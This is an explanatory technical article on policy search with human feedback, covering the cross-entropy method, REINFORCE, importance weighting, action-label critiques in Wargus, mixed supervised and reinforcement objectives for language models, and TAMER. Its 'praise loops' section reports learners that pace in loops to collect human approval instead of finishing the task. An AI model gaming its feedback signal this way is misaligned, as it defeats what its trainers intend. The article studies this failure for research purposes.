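# Policy search with human feedback: how critiques, corrections and preferences update a parametric policy, and when they save samples

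## How policy search works and why it needs so many trials

Policy search is a family of methods for improving a controller by trial and error. The controller, which may steer a robot arm, play a game or write text, follows a rule with adjustable numbers. The search tries the rule out, scores the result and changes the numbers to raise later scores. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward rather than from worked examples.

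The main drawback of policy search is the number of trials it needs. Researchers have tried to reduce that number by having people label single actions as good or bad, adjust an action up or down, take over the controls, compare two attempts, or write down what went wrong. How useful this help is depends on how the search works without it and what the trials are used for.

### The policy and the search loop

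At each time step the system is in some state s (for a robot, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects), takes an action a and receives a reward r. One run from a start state to the end is a rollout. The record of its states and actions is a trajectory, τ, and the total reward along the way is the return, R. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, and a parametric policy is one that a vector of adjustable numbers, θ, fixes completely. Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013), in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*, state the aim as finding the θ with the highest expected return:

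J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

The average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces.

For a finite menu of actions, a simple parametric policy is the log-linear one:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(f(s,a)·θ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, f(s,a) is a list of features (numbers that describe the action in that state), and θ holds one weight per feature. The policy multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, exponentiates the sum, and divides the result by the total of these exponentials over all available actions. *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) used this form for battles in the strategy game Wargus, where each of five friendly units chose which of the ten units on the map to attack. θ held 27 weights, one for each hand-written feature of a target, such as its health or the number of friendly units already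 attacking it.

Suppose the policy uses a single feature, and a unit must choose between a weak target, whose feature is 1, and a strong one, whose feature is 0. At θ = 0, it attacks each with probability 0.5. At θ = 2, it attacks the weak one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A small change in θ always makes a small change in the policy. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues contrast this with methods that estimate the value of every action and take the best, where a tiny change in an estimate can change which action is chosen.

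Deisenroth and colleagues describe the search as a loop of three steps:

1. Explore: run the policy with some randomness added, to generate varied trajectories.
2. Evaluate: score the trajectories, or the single actions in them.
3. Update: compute a new policy from the trajectories and their scores, and start again.

Policy search can add randomness to the parameters once per rollout, as the cross-entropy method does, or to the actions at every step, as the basic policy gradient does.

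### The cross-entropy method

This method keeps a probability distribution over parameter vectors, usually a normal distribution with mean θ and covariance Σ. Each iteration draws K vectors from it, runs the policy with each, and refits the distribution to only the few with the best scores, called the elite. *Follow the Winners* (2026) sets out a general form of the method before adapting it to neural networks. In the general form, the refit picks the distribution that makes the elite samples most probable. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the plain average of the elite and the new covariance is their spread around that average.

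In a simple example, a controller has one parameter, and its cost is the parameter's distance from zero. The search starts at a mean of 8 and draws 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. The best three are 3, 5 and 7, so the mean moves to 5. The spread also shrinks, from a variance of about 11.7 for all six draws to about 2.7 for the best three around their own mean.

Deisenroth and colleagues warn that this shrinkage is too fast in many algorithms, so the distribution collapses almost to a point and improvement stops early. One variant measures the spread of the elite around the old mean. In the example this gives (25 + 9 + 1)/3, again about 11.7, so the search keeps exploring as widely as before. *Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation* (Stulp and Sigaud, 2012) uses this variant and illustrates it with distance from the origin as the cost. Starting from a mean of (8, 8) and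 a variance of 9 in each direction, Stulp and Sigaud draw ten samples and keep five. The mean moves to (7.2, 6.4), so ten evaluations reduce the cost at the mean from 11.3 to 9.6 on a noise-free problem with two parameters.

This update depends only on how the samples rank. A rollout that scores far above the rest counts as much as one that barely makes it into the elite.

### The policy gradient

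The second update works out which small change in θ would raise the expected return fastest, and takes a step of size α that way:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter. The difficulty is that J depends on how the world responds to actions, which the learner doesn't know. An identity gets around this. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p for any probability p, the gradient of the expected return equals the average of R(τ) ∇ log p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of the whole trajectory. That probability is a product of factors, some from the environment and some from the policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. What remains, for N rollouts, is an estimate that the learner can compute:

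∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) (Rᵢ − b)

This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams introduced around 1990. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The baseline b is typically something like the average return. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise.

For the log-linear policy the direction has a simple form:

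∇ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) f(s,b)

This formula subtracts the average features under the current policy from the features of the chosen action, where the subscript b runs over the available actions. In the example with two targets and θ = 0, that average is 0.5, so an attack on the weak target contributes +0.5 and an attack on the strong one contributes −0.5. Suppose a rollout contains two attacks on the weak target and one on the strong, earns a return of 10 against a baseline of 6, and α is 0.1. The three contributions sum to 0.5, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 0.2, and the probability of attacking the weak target rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

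All three actions received the same credit of +4. If attacking the strong target was a mistake that the other two actions made up for, the update still reinforced it, and only more rollouts will average out the error. One partial remedy, which Deisenroth and colleagues prefer, is to credit each action only with the reward that follows it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. A better option is to use the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state, but the learner has to estimate that from data too. Sutton and colleagues judged REINFORCE much slower than methods that learn such estimates.

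### Reusing old rollouts

In their basic form, both updates discard the rollouts after each step, because the policy that generated them has since changed. Importance weighting allows some of them to be reused by giving each old rollout a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The environment's terms cancel here too. In the example, the rollout with two weak targets and one strong one had probability 0.5³ under the old policy and 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45 under the new one, so its weight is 1.09.

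Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, built a family of search algorithms on this idea, and Judah and colleagues used it to score a candidate θ on all practice rollouts so far:

U(θ) = Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

They call the estimate unbiased, which is strictly true only of the version that divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead introduces a bias that shrinks as rollouts accumulate, but usually reduces the variance.

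The trouble is that the weights are products, with one factor per decision. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) contains an exact formula for a simple case with two actions, where the old policy picks one of them with probability ρ and the new policy picks it with probability 1 − ρ. After n decisions the variance of the weight is Aⁿ − 1, with

A = (ρ³ + (1−ρ)³) / (ρ(1−ρ))

For ρ = 0.6, a modest disagreement, A is 1.17, and the variance is 3.7 after 10 decisions and about 2,200 after 50. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of the damage. It equals the number of rollouts when all weights are equal and falls towards one when a single rollout dominates. By this measure, it takes about 2,200 old rollouts of 50 decisions, on average over the long run, to match one fresh rollout. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*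 (2019) proves that the growth is exponential under fairly mild assumptions, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same problem in training language models, where every token is a decision.

Reusing old rollouts helps when the policy changes slowly. *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling* (2024) shows that as the update steps shrink, successive policies become nearly identical, the importance weights approach one, and old rollouts reduce noise in the gradient estimate much as new ones would. So importance weighting seems to help least early on, when the policy is changing fast.

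An actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action in a given state, and adjusts the policy, the actor, towards actions with high predicted returns. A replay buffer stores past steps, including those from older policies, so that the critic can learn from each one many times. Sigaud and Stulp (2018), in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, attribute much of the sample efficiency of modern methods to this combination, which also introduces bias and some instability.

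### Where the trials go

Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018) say in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* that policy search usually needs thousands of episodes. Even a hand-designed policy with only four parameters took 672 trials to learn to get hold of a ball. A neural network for grasping took about 800,000 grasps, which between 6 and 14 robot arms collected over two months. These figures are old, but the reasons for them still apply.

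A rollout may contain hundreds of decisions, but a method that scores whole episodes gets only one noisy number from it, the return. Suppose two policies differ by 1 point in average return, and single returns under each policy have a standard deviation of 10. Telling the policies apart at the usual threshold of two standard errors takes about 800 rollouts of each. Longer rollouts and less predictable environments tend to increase this standard deviation.

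The perturbations are also random, and a random direction in a space of d parameters has a typical alignment of 1/√d with the direction that would help most. That is 0.5 for four parameters, 0.19 for the 27 weights of the Wargus policy, and 0.001 for a network with a million weights. Learning which directions matter is difficult too. A full covariance matrix for 50 parameters has 1,275 separate entries, and Deisenroth and colleagues consider it hard to estimate for more than about 50 parameters. Methods that learn from every step get more out of each rollout, which is a large part of why neural-network policies can be trained at all.

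Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues survey robots that adapt in about a dozen trials without human feedback during learning. These robots rely on a well-chosen policy structure, a simulator or earlier demonstrations, and on a learned model that stands in for the real robot. A human-feedback method that needs fewer trials than unguided search may therefore still need more than these methods.

### Two kinds of efficiency

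Sample efficiency means reaching a given performance with few rollouts or environment steps. Feedback efficiency means reaching it with few human labels or little human time. Improving one can worsen the other, and which matters more depends on the task. For example, a method might cut the rollouts from 1,000 to 100 but need ten labels on each. At five seconds a label, the labeling takes 83 minutes. The method saves 15 hours on a real robot with one-minute rollouts, but only nine seconds in a simulator that runs a rollout in a hundredth of a second.

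Unguided search takes human effort too. Deisenroth and colleagues note that rollouts on a real robot typically need some human supervision, so saving rollouts may also save human time. The amount of human time counted can depend on how a study is set up. Judah and colleagues gave users 30 minutes with a system that learned only from labels and 60 minutes with one that also practised, because the users had to sit through practice that they could have left unattended outside a study.

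The human signals differ mostly in what the learner can infer from one of them.

| Signal | What the person does | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Action label | Marks an action in a state as good or bad | Which choice to make more or less likely in that state |
| Approval or disapproval | Reacts to what the policy has just done | Whether recent behaviour was better or worse than the policy's usual |
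| Correction | Says "more" or "less" | Which way to change the action, but not how far |
| Takeover | Seizes control during a rollout | Roughly when the policy was going wrong, and what to do instead |
| Preference query | Picks the better of two behaviours | The order of the two returns, but not the gap |
| Written critique | Says in words what was wrong | The place and kind of the fault, if the learner can make use of text |

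Most of these forms of feedback identify a particular moment or direction, which a return alone cannot do. Preference queries are the exception because they usually compare whole stretches of behaviour, and each answer gives at most one bit of information.

### A model of noisy comparisons

People make mistakes when they compare, and they make more of them when the options are close. The standard models capture this by letting the probability of preferring A to B rise with the difference between their returns. The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses a logistic curve:

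P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

β measures how reliable the person's answers are. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they approach certainty. With β = 1, equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

The probit model uses the normal curve instead. It supposes that the person perceives each return with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and picks whichever looks higher. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation √2 σ, so

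P(A preferred to B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If √2 σ is 1.7, the curve nearly coincides with the logistic one over the middle range, at 0.72 for a gap of 1 and 0.88 for a gap of 2.

The logistic and probit models diverge in the tails. At a gap of 10, the logistic model predicts a wrong answer about once in 22,000 comparisons and the probit model about twice in a billion. One careless click on an obvious pair can therefore distort a probit fit far more than a logistic one. Both models depend only on differences between returns, so no number of comparisons can determine a return's absolute level. Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of the returns separately from β, because doubling every return and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged.

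## Good and bad labels on actions as a second training objective

A person watching a rollout can often pick out the actions responsible for its return, which can't be identified from the return alone. Judah and colleagues built their learner around this idea. It practises on its own, then a user reviews one of its trajectories and marks actions as good or bad, and the learner takes those marks into account when it practises again.

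The user can scroll back and forth along the trajectory and mark any action that was available in a state, including ones the policy did not choose. Most states get no marks at all. The learner keeps every mark in a set C and every practice trajectory in a set T, and it looks for the parameters θ that maximise a combined objective:

J(θ) = λU(θ, T) − (1 − λ)L(θ, C)

U is the return the policy would earn, estimated from the practice rollouts. L is a loss that grows as the policy disagrees more with the marks. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the marks have no influence and the method is unguided search, while at λ = 0 it is ordinary supervised learning from the marks alone.

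U is the importance-weighted average of past returns, and its bias shrinks as rollouts accumulate. Shelton (2001) showed in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* that the bias is towards the returns of the policies already tried. If all n rollouts came from one policy, the estimated difference between two candidate policies is on average (n − 1)/n of the true difference. With ten rollouts, a true gap of 50 points is estimated as 45 on average, so the better candidate still tends to score higher, which is mostly what a search needs.

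A more serious limit is that a weighted average of past returns can never exceed the best of them. If the learner has lost every practice battle so far, the estimated return will be a loss for every θ. A person can mark actions as good even if no rollout has tried them.

### What a label implies about the other actions

Training the policy to choose an action labeled "good" lowers the probability of every other action, some of which may be just as good. For example, a user who marks one weak enemy as a good target has not ruled out attacking the weak enemy next to it.

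Judah and colleagues suppose instead that in each state s the user regards some set of actions, O(s), as equally good and better than all other actions. They call the resulting problem any-label learning, in which the policy only has to choose an action from the set. Training maximises the product, over the labelled states, of π(O(s)|s), the total probability that the policy gives to the actions in O(s). How the policy divides that probability among them does not affect the objective. In multi-label learning, by contrast, a classifier has to output every label in the set.

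Users rarely mark the whole set. They tend to mark the action that the policy took as bad, and perhaps one alternative as good. Judah and colleagues therefore add a simple model of the user, which gives the probability that an action belongs to O(s):

- 1 − ε₊ if the user marked it good, where ε₊ is the error rate of good labels
- ε₋ if the user marked it bad, where ε₋ is the error rate of bad labels
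- δ if the user left it unmarked

With ten actions there are 1,024 possible sets for each state, but the learner does not have to go through them. The expected probability of choosing an acceptable action is a sum over actions: the policy's probability of taking each one, times the chance that it is acceptable. Let π(good) and π(bad) be the policy's total probability on the actions with each mark. The sum is then

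(1 − ε₊)π(good) + ε₋π(bad) + δ(1 − π(good) − π(bad))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this, added up over the labelled states. Collecting terms gives

L = −Σ log[δ + (1 − ε₊ − δ)π(good) + (ε₋ − δ)π(bad)]

In their experiments Judah and colleagues set both error rates to zero and δ to 0.5. The bracket becomes half of 1 + π(good) − π(bad), and the loss simplifies to

L = −Σ log(1 + π(good) − π(bad)) + constant

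The constant is log 2 per labelled state. The paper omits the minus sign from this last formula, but the general formula and the surrounding text show that this is a misprint. Minimising the formula as printed would make the bad actions more likely.

### One step of the update

Suppose a policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user marks the first bad and the third good. The loss, leaving out the constant, is then −log(1 + 0.2 − 0.4) = −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

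The table gives the direction in which each action's score (the number the policy exponentiates) should move to reduce the loss fastest. For comparison, the last column gives the direction under the ordinary supervised loss, −log π(good), which treats the third action as the only right answer.

| Action | Probability | Mark | Any-label loss | Ordinary supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Bad | −0.4 | −0.4 |
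| 2 | 0.3 | None | +0.075 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Good | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | None | +0.025 | −0.1 |

A step of size 1 along the any-label direction changes the probabilities to about 0.28, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.11. The unmarked actions gain some of the probability that the bad one loses. The ordinary loss would lower the second action's probability nearly as strongly as the first's, although the user expressed no opinion about the second.

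In the Wargus policy each score is a weighted sum of features, so the learner changes θ by the sum of the four feature vectors, each multiplied by its number in the table. One mark therefore changes how the policy treats every similar target in every later battle, which is presumably why a few dozen marks can greatly improve a policy with 27 weights.

The update also depends on the constants in the user model. A δ of 0.5 means that an unmarked action is as likely as not to be acceptable. In a task where few actions are good, δ = 0.1 might be more realistic, and then the second action's score falls by 0.175 instead of rising. Raising the error rates weakens the update. With both at 0.1 and δ back at 0.5, the first action's score falls by 0.30 and the third's rises by 0.23. With both error rates at 0.5, the marks have no effect.

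One weakness of this loss is that a good mark has little effect on an action the policy almost never takes. If the mark is the only one in its state, the upward push on the action's score is π(1 − π)/(1 + π), where π is the action's current probability. The push is 0.17 when π is 0.4 but only 0.01 when π is 0.01. The ordinary supervised loss would push hardest when π is close to zero.

### Choosing the weight

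The best λ depends on the relative scale of U and L as well as on how far to trust the user. U is measured in points of return, which in Wargus can run into the hundreds, while a single labelled state usually contributes a loss of less than one. L is also a sum over labelled states, so it grows as the user adds labels, whereas U is an average and does not. A λ that balances the two after ten labels will probably be wrong after a hundred.

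Judah and colleagues found that the best value varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the marks, and they gave up on setting a schedule in advance. Instead, their learner tests several values after every critique session:

1. It plays ten practice battles and adds them to T. Each battle uses the current policy with probability 0.8. Otherwise the learner first divides θ by a random constant, which evens out the action probabilities and produces more exploration.
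2. For each of 11 values of λ, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, it finds the θ that maximises J on the stored data.
3. It runs each of the 11 resulting policies in the game a number of times and keeps the one with the highest average return.

The optimisation in the middle step uses only stored data, but the tests require new battles. The published algorithm does not add these test battles to T, and the results count only the battles in T. If each policy played five test battles, for example, there would be 55 uncounted battles for every ten counted ones. Unguided search has λ fixed at 1 and nothing to test, so a comparison at equal numbers of counted battles favours the combined system by an unknown amount.

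Choosing λ by the highest of 11 noisy averages is also unreliable when the tests are short. If all 11 policies were equally good, the choice would be random, and the highest average would exceed its policy's true value by about 1.6 standard errors in expectation.

### Replaying users' marks in Wargus

In the experiments, the learner fought the game's built-in AI. Judah and colleagues considered this task well suited to labelling actions afterwards, because the battles move too fast for people to react live or demonstrate good play. They report scores as the winning side's remaining hit points, with a minus sign when the learner loses.

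A controlled comparison replayed marks from the paper's user study. The marks came from four people, the most and the least successful teachers of the combined system on each of two maps. The learner received 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one person's marks and then practised for up to 100 battles. Each score is for the best policy found so far, averaged over five runs.

| Map | Source of marks | Number of marks | No practice | 10 battles | 20 battles | 100 battles |
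|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (unguided) | 0 | −230.9 | −188.6 | −170.5 | −79.2 |
| 1 | User 3 | 115 | −96.0 | −93.0 | 65.9 | 92.6 |
| 1 | User 4 | 33 | 160.0 | 160.0 | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| 2 | None (unguided) | 0 | −210.9 | −130.6 | −66.1 | −33.7 |
| 2 | User 1 | 36 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 87.6 |
| 2 | User 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

After 500 battles, unguided search had reached only −7.4 on the first map and 12.1 on the second. Training on the marks alone, with no practice, beat those scores for three of the four users. Unguided search does not seem to have been a weak baseline, since Judah and colleagues found that it generally did better in this game than several alternatives, including Q-learning, which learns a value for each action.

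The no-practice scores may somewhat overstate how useful the labels are without practice. Users seem to have made the labels while training the combined system, on battles fought by policies that had already practised. A user who worked with a policy that never practised would have seen different mistakes.

Practice helped most where the labels alone produced the weakest policy. It raised User 3's score by almost 190 points and User 4's by about one. The number of labels was a poor guide to their value. On the same map, User 4's 33 labels alone produced a strong policy, while User 3's 115 produced one that lost until the learner had practised.

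More labels from User 3 hurt at first. Using 75% of them instead of 50% lowered the score from −86.0 to −130.0 without practice, and from −38.2 to −88.3 after ten battles. The larger set scored higher after 20 battles, and after 100 it scored 76.8, compared with −9.0 for the smaller set. Judah and colleagues suggest that the third quarter of the labels contained errors, which could dominate when there was little practice to offset them.

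They call this the only exception to the rule that more marks helped, but their results contain a more worrying one. With the first quarter of User 2's marks (about 23), the learner did worse than unguided search at every checkpoint from 10 battles onwards and finished at −83.0 against −33.7. The 11 values of λ tested included λ = 1, which ignores the marks, so a reliable test should have prevented most of this loss. There may have been too few test battles, or policies trained on the early marks may have led practice into uninformative battles.

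### The study with ten people

The live study had ten participants who were new to the system, six of them with a computer science background. Each trained two learners on different maps, one that learned from marks alone and one that also practised. The researchers tried to balance which map and which system came first. Sessions lasted 30 minutes with marks alone and 60 minutes with the combined system. The extra time left room for practice periods of three to seven minutes, so that participants would have the chance to give each system about the same amount of advice.

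| Score reached | Marks alone | Marks plus practice |
|---|---|---|
| At least −50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| At least 0 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| At least 50 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| At least 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| At least 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The paper reports 6 of 10 for the combined system at the level of 50, but its counts for the two maps are 2 of 4 and 6 of 6, which add up to 8. After this correction, marks alone have only a slight advantage, which could easily be chance with ten people. The result is still disappointing for the combined method, because the replay experiments suggest that practice should have helped, and people spent twice as long with the system that included it.

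Judah and colleagues offer several explanations, based on questionnaires and on watching the participants. Some people found the marks-only system more pleasant because they did not have to wait and could see the effect of their marks almost immediately. Most gave it nearly twice as many marks as they gave the combined system, so the longer sessions did not equalise the amount of advice. Some practice periods also ended with poor policies that appeared to ignore the user's advice. This frustrated users and probably made their later marks worse.

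The way the learner chooses λ may have contributed. If a policy trained with λ near 1 happens to do well in a few test battles, the learner adopts it, and the user's marks have almost no influence until the next round. The replay experiments could not show how this affects people, because they used marks fixed in advance.

Judah and colleagues suggest letting users leave and check in from time to time. This would remove the waiting, and with it most of the extra human time. It would also allow much longer practice periods, which they expect to make poor policies less common. They left testing this to future work, so their experiments support the claim that a few dozen labels save many rollouts, but not that adding practice saves human time.

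### Earlier learners that took advice

Earlier systems mostly took advice as general rules. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an observer write instructions in a simple programming language. Their method inserted the instructions into the neural network that a Q-learner used to value actions, and the learner refined them with further practice. Good advice significantly increased the learner's reward, no matter when in training it arrived.

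A rule can cover many states at once, but rules can conflict. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) tested four rules in a simulated soccer exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. One rule was to hold the ball if no opponent was within eight metres. When a rule applied, the system added 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from the value of a discouraged one. Further learning could cancel the adjustment if the rule was bad. Three of the four rules helped when used alone. Combinations of two or more usually still beat no advice but did less well than single rules, possibly because contradictory recommendations cancelled out.

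Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language. Kuhlmann and colleagues were working on a program to translate rules from English, and it got about a third of new sentences completely right. Labeling actions as good or bad avoids this problem because the user only needs to know the game.

*Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002) describes an earlier, closely similar mixed objective. Rosenstein and Barto credit the general idea to Clouse and Utgoff and, independently, to Benbrahim and Franklin. Their update adds two changes to the policy's parameters. One follows the reward signal, with weight k, and the other moves the policy's action towards the one a supervisor would take, with weight 1 − k. The same k sets how much control the learner has over the action actually taken. It starts near zero and rises in each region of the state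 space as the learner visits that region more often.

Rosenstein and Barto tried this on a simulated ship that had to reach a goal across a current. The supervisor, a simple rule that always steered straight at the goal, took 1,111 seconds, and the best possible route took 536.6. With the supervisor's help, the learner reached the goal on its first trial and then moved towards the optimum, whereas the task was virtually impossible with reinforcement learning alone. They also tried 1,000 trials of pure supervised training followed by pure reinforcement learning. This performed better in the second phase, but its total reward was lower once they counted the 1,000 trials in which nothing improved.

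### The same objective in language models

The question of whether to mix the two signals or use them in sequence has come back in the training of language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers of its own that turn out to be correct. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, combine the two in a method called CHORD, which minimises

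(1 − μ) × reinforcement-learning loss + μ × supervised loss

With μ = 1 − λ, this has the same form as −J. The supervision, however, consists of complete solutions, which in the experiments came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whereas Judah and colleagues used human labels on single actions.

Zhang and colleagues start with a large μ and reduce it during training. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning is a special case, in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in one step. In their experiments the gradual schedule did better than this sequence, but the model still got worse before it got better, and it took on the long-winded style of the examples. They therefore also multiply the supervised loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability of producing that token. This reduces the influence of tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1. Similarly, under the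 any-label loss, a lone good label has less influence when the action's probability is near 0 or 1. This helps preserve a language model's existing behavior, but it is a drawback for a user trying to teach an action that the policy never takes.

Other researchers choose the weight by testing, as Judah and colleagues did. *AMFT* (2025) estimates how a small change in μ would affect performance on held-out problems and adjusts μ during training, instead of comparing 11 separate policies. More careful tuning does not always help. In *LAPO*, Gan and Zhu (2026) average the scores that two models give to each token, which is not quite the same as averaging two losses. They tried setting the mixing weight after every training step from the results on 100 held-out problems, but on a set of mathematics problems this performed about as well as a weight fixed at one half.

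*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a system that puts fixed examples and the model's own attempts into one store and trains on both with a single likelihood loss. Tokens in an example answer have a weight of one, tokens in the prompt have a weight of zero, and tokens the model produced have a weight based on the reward.

It is unclear whether mixing supervised and reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the reported gains of several mixed methods to baselines weakened by software bugs or poorly chosen settings. With those corrected, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. Corrected supervised training alone scored 52.2, more than three of the mixed methods.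 On tests outside mathematics, the best mixed method still led, 62.5 to 59.9.

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), several studies found that reinforcement learning worked better when it started from an early supervised checkpoint than from one trained for longer. In models that handle images as well as text, one study found that a supervised stage before reinforcement learning helped mainly when the original model was weak and could do harm when it was already strong.

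## Approval and disapproval as an estimate of advantage

A person can also react while the policy is running, rather than marking actions after a rollout, by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". The person doesn't need to program or be able to do the task. But the signal arrives late, and it is unclear what quantity it measures. Researchers have treated it as a reward, as evidence about which action is right, and as an estimate of the action's advantage, and each interpretation leads to a different update.

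### Predicting approval and acting to get it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It fits a function to the person's signals and then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. With a linear function, a signal h for an action with features f changes the weights w by

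w ← w + α(h − w·f) f

The term in brackets is the difference between the approval the person gave and the approval the model predicted. If the person gives no feedback, there is no update, since they may have stopped watching. The update does not use the task's own reward.

In a fast task, the learner must also work out which action the person was reacting to. TAMER spreads each signal over the recent steps, in proportion to the probability that each one prompted it. For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that people respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

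Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. In the third game it cleared 66 lines on average, while the unguided methods that Knox and Stone took from the literature cleared five or fewer. A version of the cross-entropy method eventually cleared about 349,000 lines, but it took 5,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the learner's play any further. The TAMER figures come from each trainer's third run and exclude two practice runs. Trainers were told to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of training.

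TAMER's lead was smaller in the car task, where the car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 19 trainers, TAMER did better for the first five episodes than an unguided learner tuned for performance over 20 episodes. After that the two were about equal.

### Praise loops

TAMER chooses each action using only the approval it predicts for that action. A standard reinforcement learner given the same signals as reward would add up all predicted future approval, multiplying approval k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0.

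Suppose a robot is one step from its goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and stays silent when the robot steps away. Entering the goal is worth 1. Stepping back and then forward again, for ever, is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 4.7 at γ = 0.9. The robot does better by pacing back and forth unless γ is below about 0.62. At γ = 1 the loop is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Punishing each backward step as strongly as each forward step is praised would remove the incentive, but people tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports that, in earlier data, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of the 45 were training Tetris agents that could hardly clear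 a line.

Knox and Stone then ran a reinforcement learner on each of the 19 approval models fitted to the car trainers, at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, the learner performed as badly as possible on the task with all 19 models, while collecting more predicted approval per episode than it did at γ = 0. The trainers had been giving feedback to a learner with γ = 0, though, and might have behaved differently with a learner that used a different γ.

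In a second experiment on this problem, Knox and Stone randomly assigned 42 people to train a simulated robot in a maze with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not. In 35 of the 42 fitted models, the robot could have followed some loop that earned net praise.

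The problem arises partly because the episode ends at the goal, which cuts off further praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that turning simple tasks into continuing ones, which do not end at the goal, reduced and sometimes removed the problem. Their learner could then plan ahead successfully using human approval alone. Loops caused trouble again when the learner updated its estimates mainly for nearby states, as it probably must in large tasks.

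People seem to intend their feedback as comments on individual actions rather than as rewards to be added up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) describes two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. In both, a model that treats feedback as comments fitted people's feedback better than one that treats it as rewards to maximise.

### Counting labels as evidence

If feedback is a comment on an action, a learner can use it to estimate the probability that the action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, did this with an algorithm called Advise. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. If an action is optimal, r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones have probability proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is not optimal, C and 1 − C change places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

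P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w is the surplus of "right" labels. For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones give the same answer as two "right" labels alone. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that only one action is optimal in each state. The probability of each action is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. With C = 0.8, three actions with surpluses of 2, 0 and −1 get weights of 16, 1 and 0.25, which normalize to probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01.

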